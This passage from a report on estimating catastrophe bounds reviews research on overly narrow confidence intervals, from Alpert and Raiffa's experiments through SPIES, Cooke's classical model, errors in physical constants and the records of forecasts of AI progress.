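The students gave five quantiles for each of ten quantities. Everyone gave the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles, but the wording for the two extreme values differed between four subgroups. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, tabulate how often the truth fell outside the extremes:

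| What the students gave as extremes | Misses if calibrated | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.001 and 0.999 quantiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | no stated level | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | no stated level | 38% |

The 50% intervals, which ran from the 0.25 to the 0.75 quantile, contained the truth 33% of the time, 17 percentage points less than they should have. The 98% intervals fell 44 points short. Asking for 99.8% intervals, which should miss a tenth as often as 98% intervals, hardly helped. Students who gave them missed 40% of the time instead of 0.2%.

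Alpert and Raiffa then gave three more groups feedback. These students assessed ten quantities, received a report on their results with the plea "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and assessed ten more. In two groups, the 98% intervals missed the true value 39% of the time before the feedback and 23% after. In the third, misses fell from 21% to 9%. Longer training also helped in later studies. In one described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, four sessions with extensive feedback cut misses from 39% to 12%, which is still six times the stated rate of 2%.

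People can give intervals that are too narrow even when they have good data. In a 1973 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 31 people gave 98% intervals for 14 quantities, with extensive historical data for each. For a question about the consumer price index, they saw every quarterly value from the previous eight years. The true value fell outside their intervals 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest historical value would have contained the true value. The other three series rose or fell steadily, and a simple extension of the trend would have come close. An analyst can use the same comparison as a simple check, and ask for a reason whenever a judged upper bound is lower than a value that has already occurred.

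Most later experiments use 90% intervals. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) puts typical coverage for these at about 50%, with most results between 30% and 60%.

### What expertise changes

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether people who know a subject give better intervals. Their participants were 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 quantities about the IT industry and 20 about the university, so each group served as the experts on one subject and the novices on the other. This design separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age.

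On questions that asked for a percentage, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that chance could explain. The experts knew more, so the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, which should have raised coverage. But their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On questions that asked for a quantity, experts did modestly better than novices, with 43% coverage against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the novices had trouble making their intervals wide enough for IT figures that averaged 27 billion.

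The experts' intervals were still more informative. But for someone who needs a bound that the true value rarely exceeds, asking an expert adds little safety. People don't expect this. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students expected experts to achieve about 75% coverage.

Professional auditors did much better in one study, where their 98% intervals for account balances in financial statements contained the true balance 93% of the time. The auditors had received detailed training in probability distributions and could revise their answers after consulting the experimenters. The study had no comparison group, so McKenzie and colleagues can't tell how much of the result came from auditing expertise.

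### One range or two separate bounds

The simplest change to the question is to ask for each end of the interval separately. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes how Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman did this in 2004. Some people gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave a value they were 90% sure was too low and, separately, one they were 90% sure was too high. Both requests imply an 80% interval, but according to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%.

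*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) summarises Soll and Klayman's explanation that people search their memory again for each bound and so draw on more evidence. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (2005), Teigen and Jørgensen likewise suggest asking separate "more than" and "less than" questions to get wider intervals. They also suggest asking people to exclude values, for example by naming an improbably high value.

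Asking for each bound separately doesn't reliably improve coverage, however. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead, both as a 90% range and as separate 5% and 95% quantiles. Coverage was 74% in both formats. The separate bounds were wider on average (33°F versus 24°F), but much of the difference came from a few people who named extreme temperatures.

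For a tail bound, asking separately still makes sense because the analyst needs only the upper end.

### Judging an interval instead of producing one

People seem to recognize that their intervals are too narrow when asked how confident they are in them. Teigen and Jørgensen ran five experiments and found that people could have 50% confidence or less in intervals meant to be 90% certain, and actual coverage was lower still. The width of the intervals also stayed about the same whether people were asked for high or low confidence, so overconfidence was large for 90% intervals and smaller for 50% ones.

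An analyst can use this by supplying the values and asking only for probabilities. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a test of this approach by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards. One group gave quantiles for 20 quantities, and 34% of the true values fell outside their 98% intervals. Another group received five values for each quantity and estimated probabilities, such as how likely it was that Canada's population exceeded 25 million. Only 5% of the true values fell outside the 98% intervals implied by their answers. But each group had only seven to nine people, and the experimenters' choice of values may have hinted at the answers.

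In 2004 Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin turned the idea into a procedure, which Haran and colleagues describe. The analyst chooses a confidence level, say 90%, and presents an interval around some starting value. The respondent judges how likely the interval is to contain the true value. If the answer is above 90%, the analyst presents a narrower interval, and if it is below 90%, a wider one. They repeat this until the respondent's answer is 90%.

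The same steps can find an upper bound. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 6% chance that next year's cyber damage will exceed $10 billion. The analyst asks about $30 billion and the expert says 3%, then asks about $80 billion and the expert says 1%. The 1% bound is then $80 billion, although the expert never had to come up with that figure.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin found less overprecision with this procedure than when people produced intervals directly. But when the same people went back to producing intervals themselves, their intervals were as narrow as before, so the procedure had not taught them to give better ones. The procedure's final step also depends on whether people can tell a 1% chance from a 3% one, which is a separate problem for very rare events.

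### Letting people choose their confidence level

If people give much the same interval whatever confidence level the analyst requests, the analyst can ask for an interval without specifying a level. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues used this idea in a four-step format in 2010. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then says how confident they are that the interval contains the truth.

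*How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the main result, which is that 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The shortfall was 11.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 3.5 to 20.3 points. Soll and Klayman, also using 80% intervals but with different people and questions, found a shortfall of 41 points when people gave a single range and 23 when they gave each bound separately.

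The format leaves the analyst with intervals at whatever levels the experts chose. Turning these into 1% bounds requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the assumption can matter more than the expert's answer. Suppose an expert's best guess for cyber damage is $3 billion, and the interval runs from $1 billion to $9 billion with 70% confidence. The analyst could get a 98% interval in any of these ways:

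- Stretching the distance between the best guess and the upper limit in proportion to the confidence level, by 98/70, puts the upper end at $11.4 billion.
- Extending the upper half as a bell curve puts it at $16.5 billion.
- Treating the *logarithm* of damage as a bell curve, which gives a fatter upper tail, puts it at about $35 billion.

The expert has said nothing that favours one of these over another. For a 1% bound, the analyst would do better to ask about the tail directly and keep the four-step format for intervals nearer the middle of the distribution.

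### A probability for every part of the scale

Haran and colleagues made people consider every possible outcome. Their format, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), divides the whole range of outcomes into bins, and the respondent gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. To get a 90% interval, the researchers start with the most probable bin and add neighbouring ones until the total is as close to 90% as possible without exceeding it. They then add the fraction of the next bin needed to reach 90%.

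They tested SPIES in three experiments:

| | Task | Coverage of 90% intervals given directly | Coverage of 90% intervals from SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Temperature in Pittsburgh | 74% | 88% |
| Experiment 2 | Temperature in Washington, DC | 29% | 74% |
| Experiment 3 | Years when US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

In Experiment 1, the 88% was statistically indistinguishable from 90%, so Haran and colleagues concluded that SPIES had eliminated overprecision. This evidence is weaker than it looks because everyone forecast nearly the same thing. The actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F, and one cold spell could have changed every score. Experiment 2 had the same weakness, and the 29% came from only 24 people.

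Experiment 3 is more informative because its 334 participants answered questions about 16 presidents, whose first elections were spread over the century. The SPIES intervals were 36 years wide, twice as wide as the direct ones, but they still missed 23% of the time, more than twice the stated miss rate. The SPIES midpoints were no closer to the truth than the direct ones in any of the experiments, so the better coverage didn't come from better guesses.

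Finer bins also led to narrower intervals. In Experiment 2, some people saw 10 bins and others saw 20 over the same range. Those with 20 bins spread their probability over more of them (about six instead of four), but not enough to make up for the bins' smaller size.

### Whether the bins change what people believe

Haran and colleagues thought that SPIES worked by making people consider outcomes they would otherwise overlook. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons cast doubt on this with ten preregistered studies, meaning that they committed to their methods and analyses in advance.

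Hu and Simmons objected that the earlier experiments measured confidence differently in each condition. Someone given ten bins may feel obliged to put some probability in most of them, even those that seem impossible, which widens the implied interval even though the person is no less sure. To avoid this, Hu and Simmons asked everyone for a best guess, had only some people fill in bins, and then asked everyone the same questions about how confident they were in their guess.

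The researchers expected filling in bins to make people less confident, but found that it usually made them more confident. In Study 2, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score and estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the result. That estimate was 4 percentage points higher among fans who also filled in bins. The increase was about 5 percentage points in two studies of basketball games. The order in which people guessed and filled in the bins made no difference. One study found no effect, and none found a significant decrease. People were already overconfident in every condition, so the added confidence made their overconfidence worse.

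Later studies indicated that assigning probabilities caused the increase in confidence. People's confidence stayed about the same when they only ticked the bins that might contain the answer, but usually rose when they also assigned probabilities to the bins. Hu and Simmons suggest that people see that they have put most of the probability around their guess and take this as support for it.

The bins nevertheless produced wider 90% intervals than direct questions in most of the studies that compared them. Hu and Simmons also found signs of the obligation they had suspected. In the basketball studies, some people first ticked the bins they considered possible and then assigned probabilities. Between 62% and 65% of them gave some probability to bins they had just left unticked. These people may instead have changed their minds about what was possible, and the studies weren't designed to separate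 the two explanations.

Both results can be true, because a person can become more confident in their best guess and still put more probability in the far bins. The confidence questions in these studies are about the middle of the distribution, so they don't directly test whether a tail bound got better or worse.

When a bound is wider than the respondent's beliefs justify, its width may depend on the bins the analyst drew. This is a problem even for an analyst who only needs the bound to be wide enough and doesn't care whether the respondent believed in it. Suppose an expert is certain that damage will stay below $20 billion and thinks it 60% likely to be under $10 billion. The analyst offers ten bins, each $10 billion wide, up to $100 billion. If the expert uses only the first two bins, the implied 1% bound is just under $20 billion. If the expert also puts 1% in each of the other eight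 because they were offered, the bound is $90 billion. With twenty such bins, up to $200 billion, putting 1% in every bin after the second would give a bound of $190 billion.

The polite additions barely change the 90% interval, which ends at $17.5 billion without them and $19.5 billion with them, because the SPIES calculation leaves out the least likely bins. Experiments on 90% intervals are therefore a poor guide to how SPIES behaves at 1%. If the top bin has no upper limit, as in "above $100 billion", and the expert gives it more than 1%, the 1% bound lies somewhere inside that bin, and the answers don't determine where. The analyst can still use SPIES for tail bounds, but has to fix the bins in advance and check the resulting bounds on questions with known answers, even if the respondent grows more confident.

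### Why the intervals are too narrow

Psychologists first attributed overly narrow intervals to anchoring. Lichtenstein and colleagues, following Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, explain that people start from a best guess and adjust too little. Asking for the middle of the distribution first should then make the extremes worse, but a 1975 study found the opposite. People's 98% intervals missed the true value 8% of the time when they gave the middle quantiles first, and 16% of the time when they gave the extremes first. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because people may have had a best guess in mind in both cases.

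A second explanation is that people rely on a few examples from memory. Juslin, Winman and Hansson developed this idea in 2007, and a simplified version shows how much it could explain. Suppose someone recalls n comparable cases at random and gives the lowest and highest as the interval. A new case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and it falls inside the interval unless it takes the first or last place. Coverage is therefore

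(n − 1) / (n + 1).

The expected coverage of the range of recalled cases is 50% with three cases, about the typical coverage of people's 90% intervals, and 60% with four. A person would need to recall 99 cases to reach 98% and 999 to reach 99.8%. Asking for a more extreme level can't help if people recall nothing more extreme, which fits Alpert and Raiffa's finding that 99.8% intervals did hardly better than 98% intervals.

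The same idea explains why people judge intervals better than they produce them. The share of recalled cases above a given value is correct on average, even in a small sample. But this advantage helps little far out in the tail. If the true chance of exceeding some value is 1%, a person who recalls four cases will find none above it 96% of the time, and the rest of the time will find at least 25% of them above it.

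A related explanation is that people search too narrowly. Haran and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people became less confident in an answer after they had to think of evidence against it. Hu and Simmons's results limit this explanation, because looking over the full list of possible outcomes didn't reliably lower confidence. In follow-up studies, some people did become less confident after filling in bins, and many of them said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered. An analyst may therefore need to give reasons an extreme outcome could happen, instead of just listing it.

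Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found that people can be aware of their ignorance and still fail to allow for it. When asked about quantities that vary from case to case, such as commuting times, people gave distributions about as spread out as the real ones. Someone who doesn't know exactly where the real distribution lies should give a wider one, to cover that uncertainty too.

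The resulting error grows toward the tails. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster's guess about its centre has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The forecast should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. If the forecaster uses 1 instead, the misses are as follows:

| Nominal level | Stated misses | Actual misses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
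| 90% | 10% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 98% | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 43 |

The last explanation is that people trade accuracy for informativeness. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000, after one person estimated $480,000 to $520,000 and another estimated $200,000 to $800,000. Only the wide interval contains the price, but many people would consider the narrow one the better answer. Very wide ranges are unhelpful in ordinary conversation, and people may carry the habit of avoiding them into experiments. An analyst can counter this habit by explaining that the bound will set a safety margin, so a narrow answer has no value in itself.

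### Whether the experiments exaggerate

If people are mostly trying to be informative, their intervals may be a poor measure of how sure they are. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* starts from the fact that asking for a single range and asking for two separate bounds should produce the same interval, but don't, so at least one of the questions must measure something besides people's beliefs. Teigen and Jørgensen's results support this argument, because people who have only 50% confidence in their "90%" intervals can't be as overconfident as the label implies. Hu and Simmons's results also support it, because the width of people's intervals was almost unrelated to whether they would bet on their predictions.

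A comment under the essay adds that most of these studies don't reward honest intervals. Two studies suggest that rewards wouldn't fix overprecision. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a study in which neither course credit nor feedback from a scoring rule changed the number of misses. Moore and Healy's quiz-takers were overprecise even though their pay rewarded honest probabilities.

People are also overconfident when they aren't asked for an interval. Football fans in Hu and Simmons's study gave their predictions a 60.5% chance of being within five points of the result, but only 37.7% of the predictions were. When people predicted only the winner, they gave their choice a 69% chance on average and were right 60% of the time. The interval experiments probably overstate how overconfident people are, but people are still substantially overconfident when the question is as plain as possible.

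The dispute matters less to someone who has to use the bound, since the actual outcome will exceed it too often in either case, but it does affect the remedy. Better questions can fix an error that comes from how people understand the request, while an error in their beliefs calls for more evidence or a correction based on past misses.

### Levels beyond 98%

The experiments provide the least evidence about the levels that matter most for catastrophes. The studies of separate bounds and of the four-step format used 80% intervals, and those of SPIES and of expertise used 90%. An upper bound with a 1% chance of being exceeded corresponds to the top of a 98% interval, the most extreme level in nearly all the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulate. These studies also count misses at both ends together, so they don't show how often the truth exceeded the upper bound.

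The only higher numerical level in that table is 99.8%, from Alpert and Raiffa's first experiment. The upper end of a 99.8% interval is a 1-in-1,000 upper bound. The result at that level comes from 500 intervals given by about fifty students, who all answered the same ten questions. The groups that received feedback gave only 98% intervals, so the experiment can't show whether training helps at 99.8%.

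## Experts' past bounds compared with what happened

The volunteers in those experiments mostly answered quiz questions with nothing at stake. Professionals publish estimates in their own fields, and many of these can now be checked against later measurements and events. Physicists have one of the longest records, having published error margins for the speed of light since the nineteenth century.

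### Errors in physical constants

Physicists usually report a measurement with a standard error, the typical size of the error they expect. If errors follow a bell curve, about one measurement in 370 should be off by more than three standard errors. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, based on their 1986 article) reports that Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by about three standard errors. He had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air, and the error was discovered 15 years later. In another case, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973, but later, more accurate results differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

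To find out how common such errors are, Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed the history of several constants. They converted the reported errors into 98% intervals by assuming a bell curve, then counted how often newer results fell outside. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) tabulates six sets of these results. The miss rates range from 0%, in a set of only seven cases, to 29%. The largest set, with 306 cases, has a miss rate of 7%. Across all six sets the rate is about 10%, five times the 2% expected for 98% intervals. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) gives a higher range for the same research, about 10% to 40%.

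Physicists therefore did better than Alpert and Raiffa's business students, whose 98% intervals missed 46% of the time. But a miss rate doesn't show how far off the misses were. Bailey examined this in *Not Normal* (2016), using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined standard error. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than two, five and ten combined standard errors. The "laboratory comparisons" come from studies in which many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer.

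| | More than 2 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Laboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | effectively zero |

The constants did worse than ordinary particle measurements at every distance, so a quantity's importance doesn't guarantee good error estimates. Newton's gravitational constant, which is hard to measure, accounted for much of the poor result, and the tail was lighter without it.

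Bailey found that Student-t distributions fit the disagreements best. These look like bell curves in the middle, but far from the centre the chance of exceeding a distance z follows a power law, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/z^ν. The exponent ν (the "degrees of freedom") was between about 1.6 and 3.5 in his main data sets. With ν = 2, doubling the distance cuts the probability only to about a quarter.

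This matters to anyone who corrects intervals by multiplying their width. The next table shows how many standard errors an interval must extend on each side of the estimate if the errors follow a bell curve, and if they follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 2.

| Interval | Bell curve | Student-t, ν = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.96 | 4.30 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 9.92 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 31.6 | 9.6 |

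Suppose an analyst learns from past misses that 95% intervals should have been 2.2 times as wide, and widens the 99.9% intervals by the same factor. The widened intervals would still miss the true value 1.9% of the time, 19 times the stated rate.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter model how such tails can arise. Each error follows a bell curve, but the true standard deviation is larger than the reported one by a factor that varies from case to case. The reported figure is nearly right in most cases but far too small in a few, and those few produce the large errors. For physical and environmental measurements, the fitted model puts about 25% of outcomes more than two reported standard deviations from the estimate, compared with 5% for a bell curve.

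For forecasts of population and energy use, the figure is almost 50%. The energy data include nearly 400 projections of US demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The 1987 projections were generally more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were as large relative to the ranges as in the earlier projections. The US Department of Energy hadn't stated a probability for its ranges, so the researchers assumed 68%. If the department meant a lower probability, the forecasters were less overconfident than the model implies.

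Bailey gives examples of what causes errors far out in the tails. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 becquerels per kilogram, with a stated error of less than one, when the true value was about 31. At LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, electric currents leaking from the local railway disturbed the magnets and therefore the measurements. Nobody thought of the railway for the first five years, so an analysis of the known sources of error would have left it out.

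### Professionals who get feedback

Weather forecasters have a much better record. Winkler and colleagues describe 17,514 rain forecasts by professionals in Chicago. The stated probabilities almost perfectly matched how often it rained. In another study, forecasters gave 75% intervals for temperatures, and 21% of the outcomes fell outside them, slightly fewer than the expected 25%. Winkler and colleagues credit repetition, good data, quick feedback and rewards for accuracy.

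That skill may not extend to the tails. In a 1971 study, weather forecasters gave distributions for temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, and 30% of the outcomes fell outside their 98% intervals. They assigned probabilities to fixed ranges instead of naming quantiles, so they may have done worse partly because of this method and not only because the level was extreme.

Specialists who don't get regular feedback often give intervals that are too narrow, as the students did. When the mathematician Roger Cooke asked ten experts about the reliability of space systems, 35 of the 80 true values fell outside their 90% intervals. But experts on the same panel can differ a great deal in how reliable their intervals are, and Cooke built a method that uses those differences.

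### Cooke's classical model

The classical model tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and gives more weight to those who do well. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) sets out the calculations. In the common three-quantile version, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question, which divide the scale into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest.

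Suppose experts A and B have answered ten seed questions about past cyberattacks:

| True values in each bin | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The analyst measures how far the counts n are from the expected counts e with the likelihood-ratio statistic

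2 Σ nᵢ ln(nᵢ / eᵢ).

The statistic is 0.89 for expert A and 12.3 for expert B. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. With many questions, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives scores of 0.83 for A and 0.006 for B.

The information score measures sharpness. For each question, the analyst finds the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends this range by a margin, usually 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over the range:

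Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability in bin i and wᵢ is the share of the range that the bin covers. Suppose A and B belong to a larger panel whose answers make the range 0 to $100 billion on each question. If A's quantiles are typically $20, $40 and $70 billion, A's score is 0.39. If B's are $30, $40 and $50 billion, B's score is 1.15. In practice the analyst averages the scores over the questions.

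An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, which is 0.32 for A and 0.007 for B. If the analyst combines only these two experts, A gets 98% of the weight even though B is nearly three times as informative. Cooke intended calibration to dominate, and it does because calibration scores in a panel can differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three. The method also needs a cut-off, often 0.05 or 0.01, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it. The cut-off makes the score proper in the long run, and here it would exclude B. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

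Cooke doesn't use the interval score or the CRPS for this because both let sharpness make up for poor calibration. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster spreads probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, and another from 0.3 to 0.7. Outcomes fall outside the wide forecast's range 30% of the time and outside the narrow one's 60% of the time, yet both forecasts have an expected CRPS of 0.197. The CRPS is still proper, so the objection is only to how it ranks imperfect experts.

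### Do performance weights work?

Cooke reports results for 58 panels from 2006 to 2021, with 615 experts and 693 seed questions. Performance weights gave a better calibration score than equal weights in 45 panels and a higher information score in 56. But these comparisons use the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights.

Even so, equal weighting rarely led to poor calibration. In Cooke's table, the equally weighted and performance-weighted combinations each have a calibration score of at least 0.05 in 55 of the 58 panels, so performance weighting improved sharpness more consistently than calibration. Someone who mainly wants a bound that holds gets much of the benefit from averaging the experts' distributions equally, because one expert's wide distribution widens the average. In one Spanish panel, both combinations scored below 0.0001,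 so neither weighting helped.

A fairer test sets the weights using some seed questions and evaluates them on others. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reviews several such tests. In 2008, Lin and Cheng found that performance weights did better than equal weights across 28 studies, though by less than in the original comparisons. In 2009, they left out one question at a time in 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two. However, according to the review, Lin and Cheng's figures for the original comparisons differ greatly from those in the original studies.

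Leaving out one question at a time may also bias the test against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's score, so the expert gets extra weight on that question.

To avoid relying on a single split of the questions, Eggstaff and colleagues in 2013 set the weights in 62 studies using every possible set of seed questions, testing each time on the rest. Performance weights did better in 45 studies (73%), and their combined score was typically about 2.5 times as high. According to a later analysis cited by Cooke, a difference this consistent would be extremely unlikely by chance. However, the combined score is the product of calibration and information, the same quantity that sets the weights, and it doesn't show how often the upper bounds alone failed.

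Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts in a panel differ in skill, by shuffling the answers among them 1,000 times. If the differences were due to luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. Taken together, the 58 panels clearly didn't, although Cooke estimates that luck could explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of them.

Performance weighting can also leave a panel depending on one person. In the Asian carp study, 11 fisheries experts answered 15 seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76. The version of the model that sets the cut-off to maximize the combined score gave one expert all the weight. The panel's tail estimate is then that expert's alone, and it omits any danger the expert hasn't thought of.

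### Why seed questions don't test a 99.9% bound

If a calibrated expert answers ten seed questions, an average of 0.5 true values will fall above the expert's 95% quantiles. Cooke says that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts. They reveal even less about the 99.9% quantile, because the experts never state one. Suppose two experts give the same 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed question, but one's beliefs follow a normal distribution and the other's follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 2. The second expert's 99.9% bound is about four times as far from the median as the first's, yet their calibration scores will be identical whatever the true values are.

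The calibration score also doesn't depend on the size of a miss. If four true values exceed expert B's 95% quantiles, B's score is 0.006 whether the excess is 1% or a hundredfold. The analyst can look at the sizes separately, but they don't affect the weights.

If an analyst nevertheless reads a 99.9% bound off the model, the number comes mostly from the model's settings. The model spreads expert A's last 5% of probability evenly between the 95% quantile ($70 billion) and the top of the range ($100 billion), which puts A's 99.9% bound at $99.4 billion. If the analyst extends the range by 50% instead of 10%, the top rises to $133 billion and the bound to $132 billion, although A's answers are the same. Cooke acknowledges that expert judgment constrains the tails poorly, and chose an information score that isn't sensitive to them.

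Pooling the panels wouldn't provide enough seed questions to check 99.9% bounds. If a single expert had given such bounds for all 693 questions and no true value had exceeded them, the analyst could conclude only that, assuming the questions are independent, the exceedance rate is below about 0.4%.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI test people on questions closer to AI risk. Some early ones concern MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. In December 2021, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus what the best MATH score would be by 2025 (*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, 2021). The site shows a community forecast of 95%, and the result was 94.8%. The question stayed open until January 1, 2025, so the forecast may reflect scores that models had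 already reached, and its closeness to the result isn't evidence of foresight.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides forecasts with a fixed date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in the risks under discussion, and others were superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records. They deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

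By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
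| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, so a 95% interval for the year, with 2.5% left at each end, would have just missed it. The same rapid improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so they aren't four independent failures.

Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for specialists. Raising every forecast of technological change would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse.

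Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

A newer survey also recorded intervals. The organisation AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. About a third of those who answered each question added an 80% interval. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how often these contained the outcome:

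| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |
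| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the stated 80% and much better than in most laboratory experiments. But the intervals concern only seven outcomes. If revenue had been $18 billion instead of $30.4 billion, the same forecasts might have had far higher coverage on that question. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% after publication.

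Revenue is also the question most like catastrophic damage, because it has no upper limit, whereas most of the benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%, which limits how far a forecast can fall short. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year. Many respondents assumed it would keep growing two to three times a year, and they started from a figure that was already months old. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

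The FrontierMath forecasts show how one event can shift all forecasters' errors at once. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25% while the survey was open. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was about 10% above.

AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives January 25 as the entry deadline, so the year those forecasts cover isn't over.

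### Whether a good record carries over

Using any of these records to judge a catastrophe estimate assumes that people who did well on questions with known answers will also do well on questions without them. But the questions with known answers are a selected group. Bailey included only quantities that researchers had measured at least five times, and Cooke's seed questions must be ones the analyst can check. The 38 short-term XPT questions resolved first, and many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute gives this as one reason predicting no change did so well.

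Agreement among experts can also make their track record look better than it is. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree more than those published further apart, probably because researchers share methods or expectations. He expects the tails would be even heavier without this effect. An analyst who judged a bound by whether other current estimates fell below it would miss any error they all shared.

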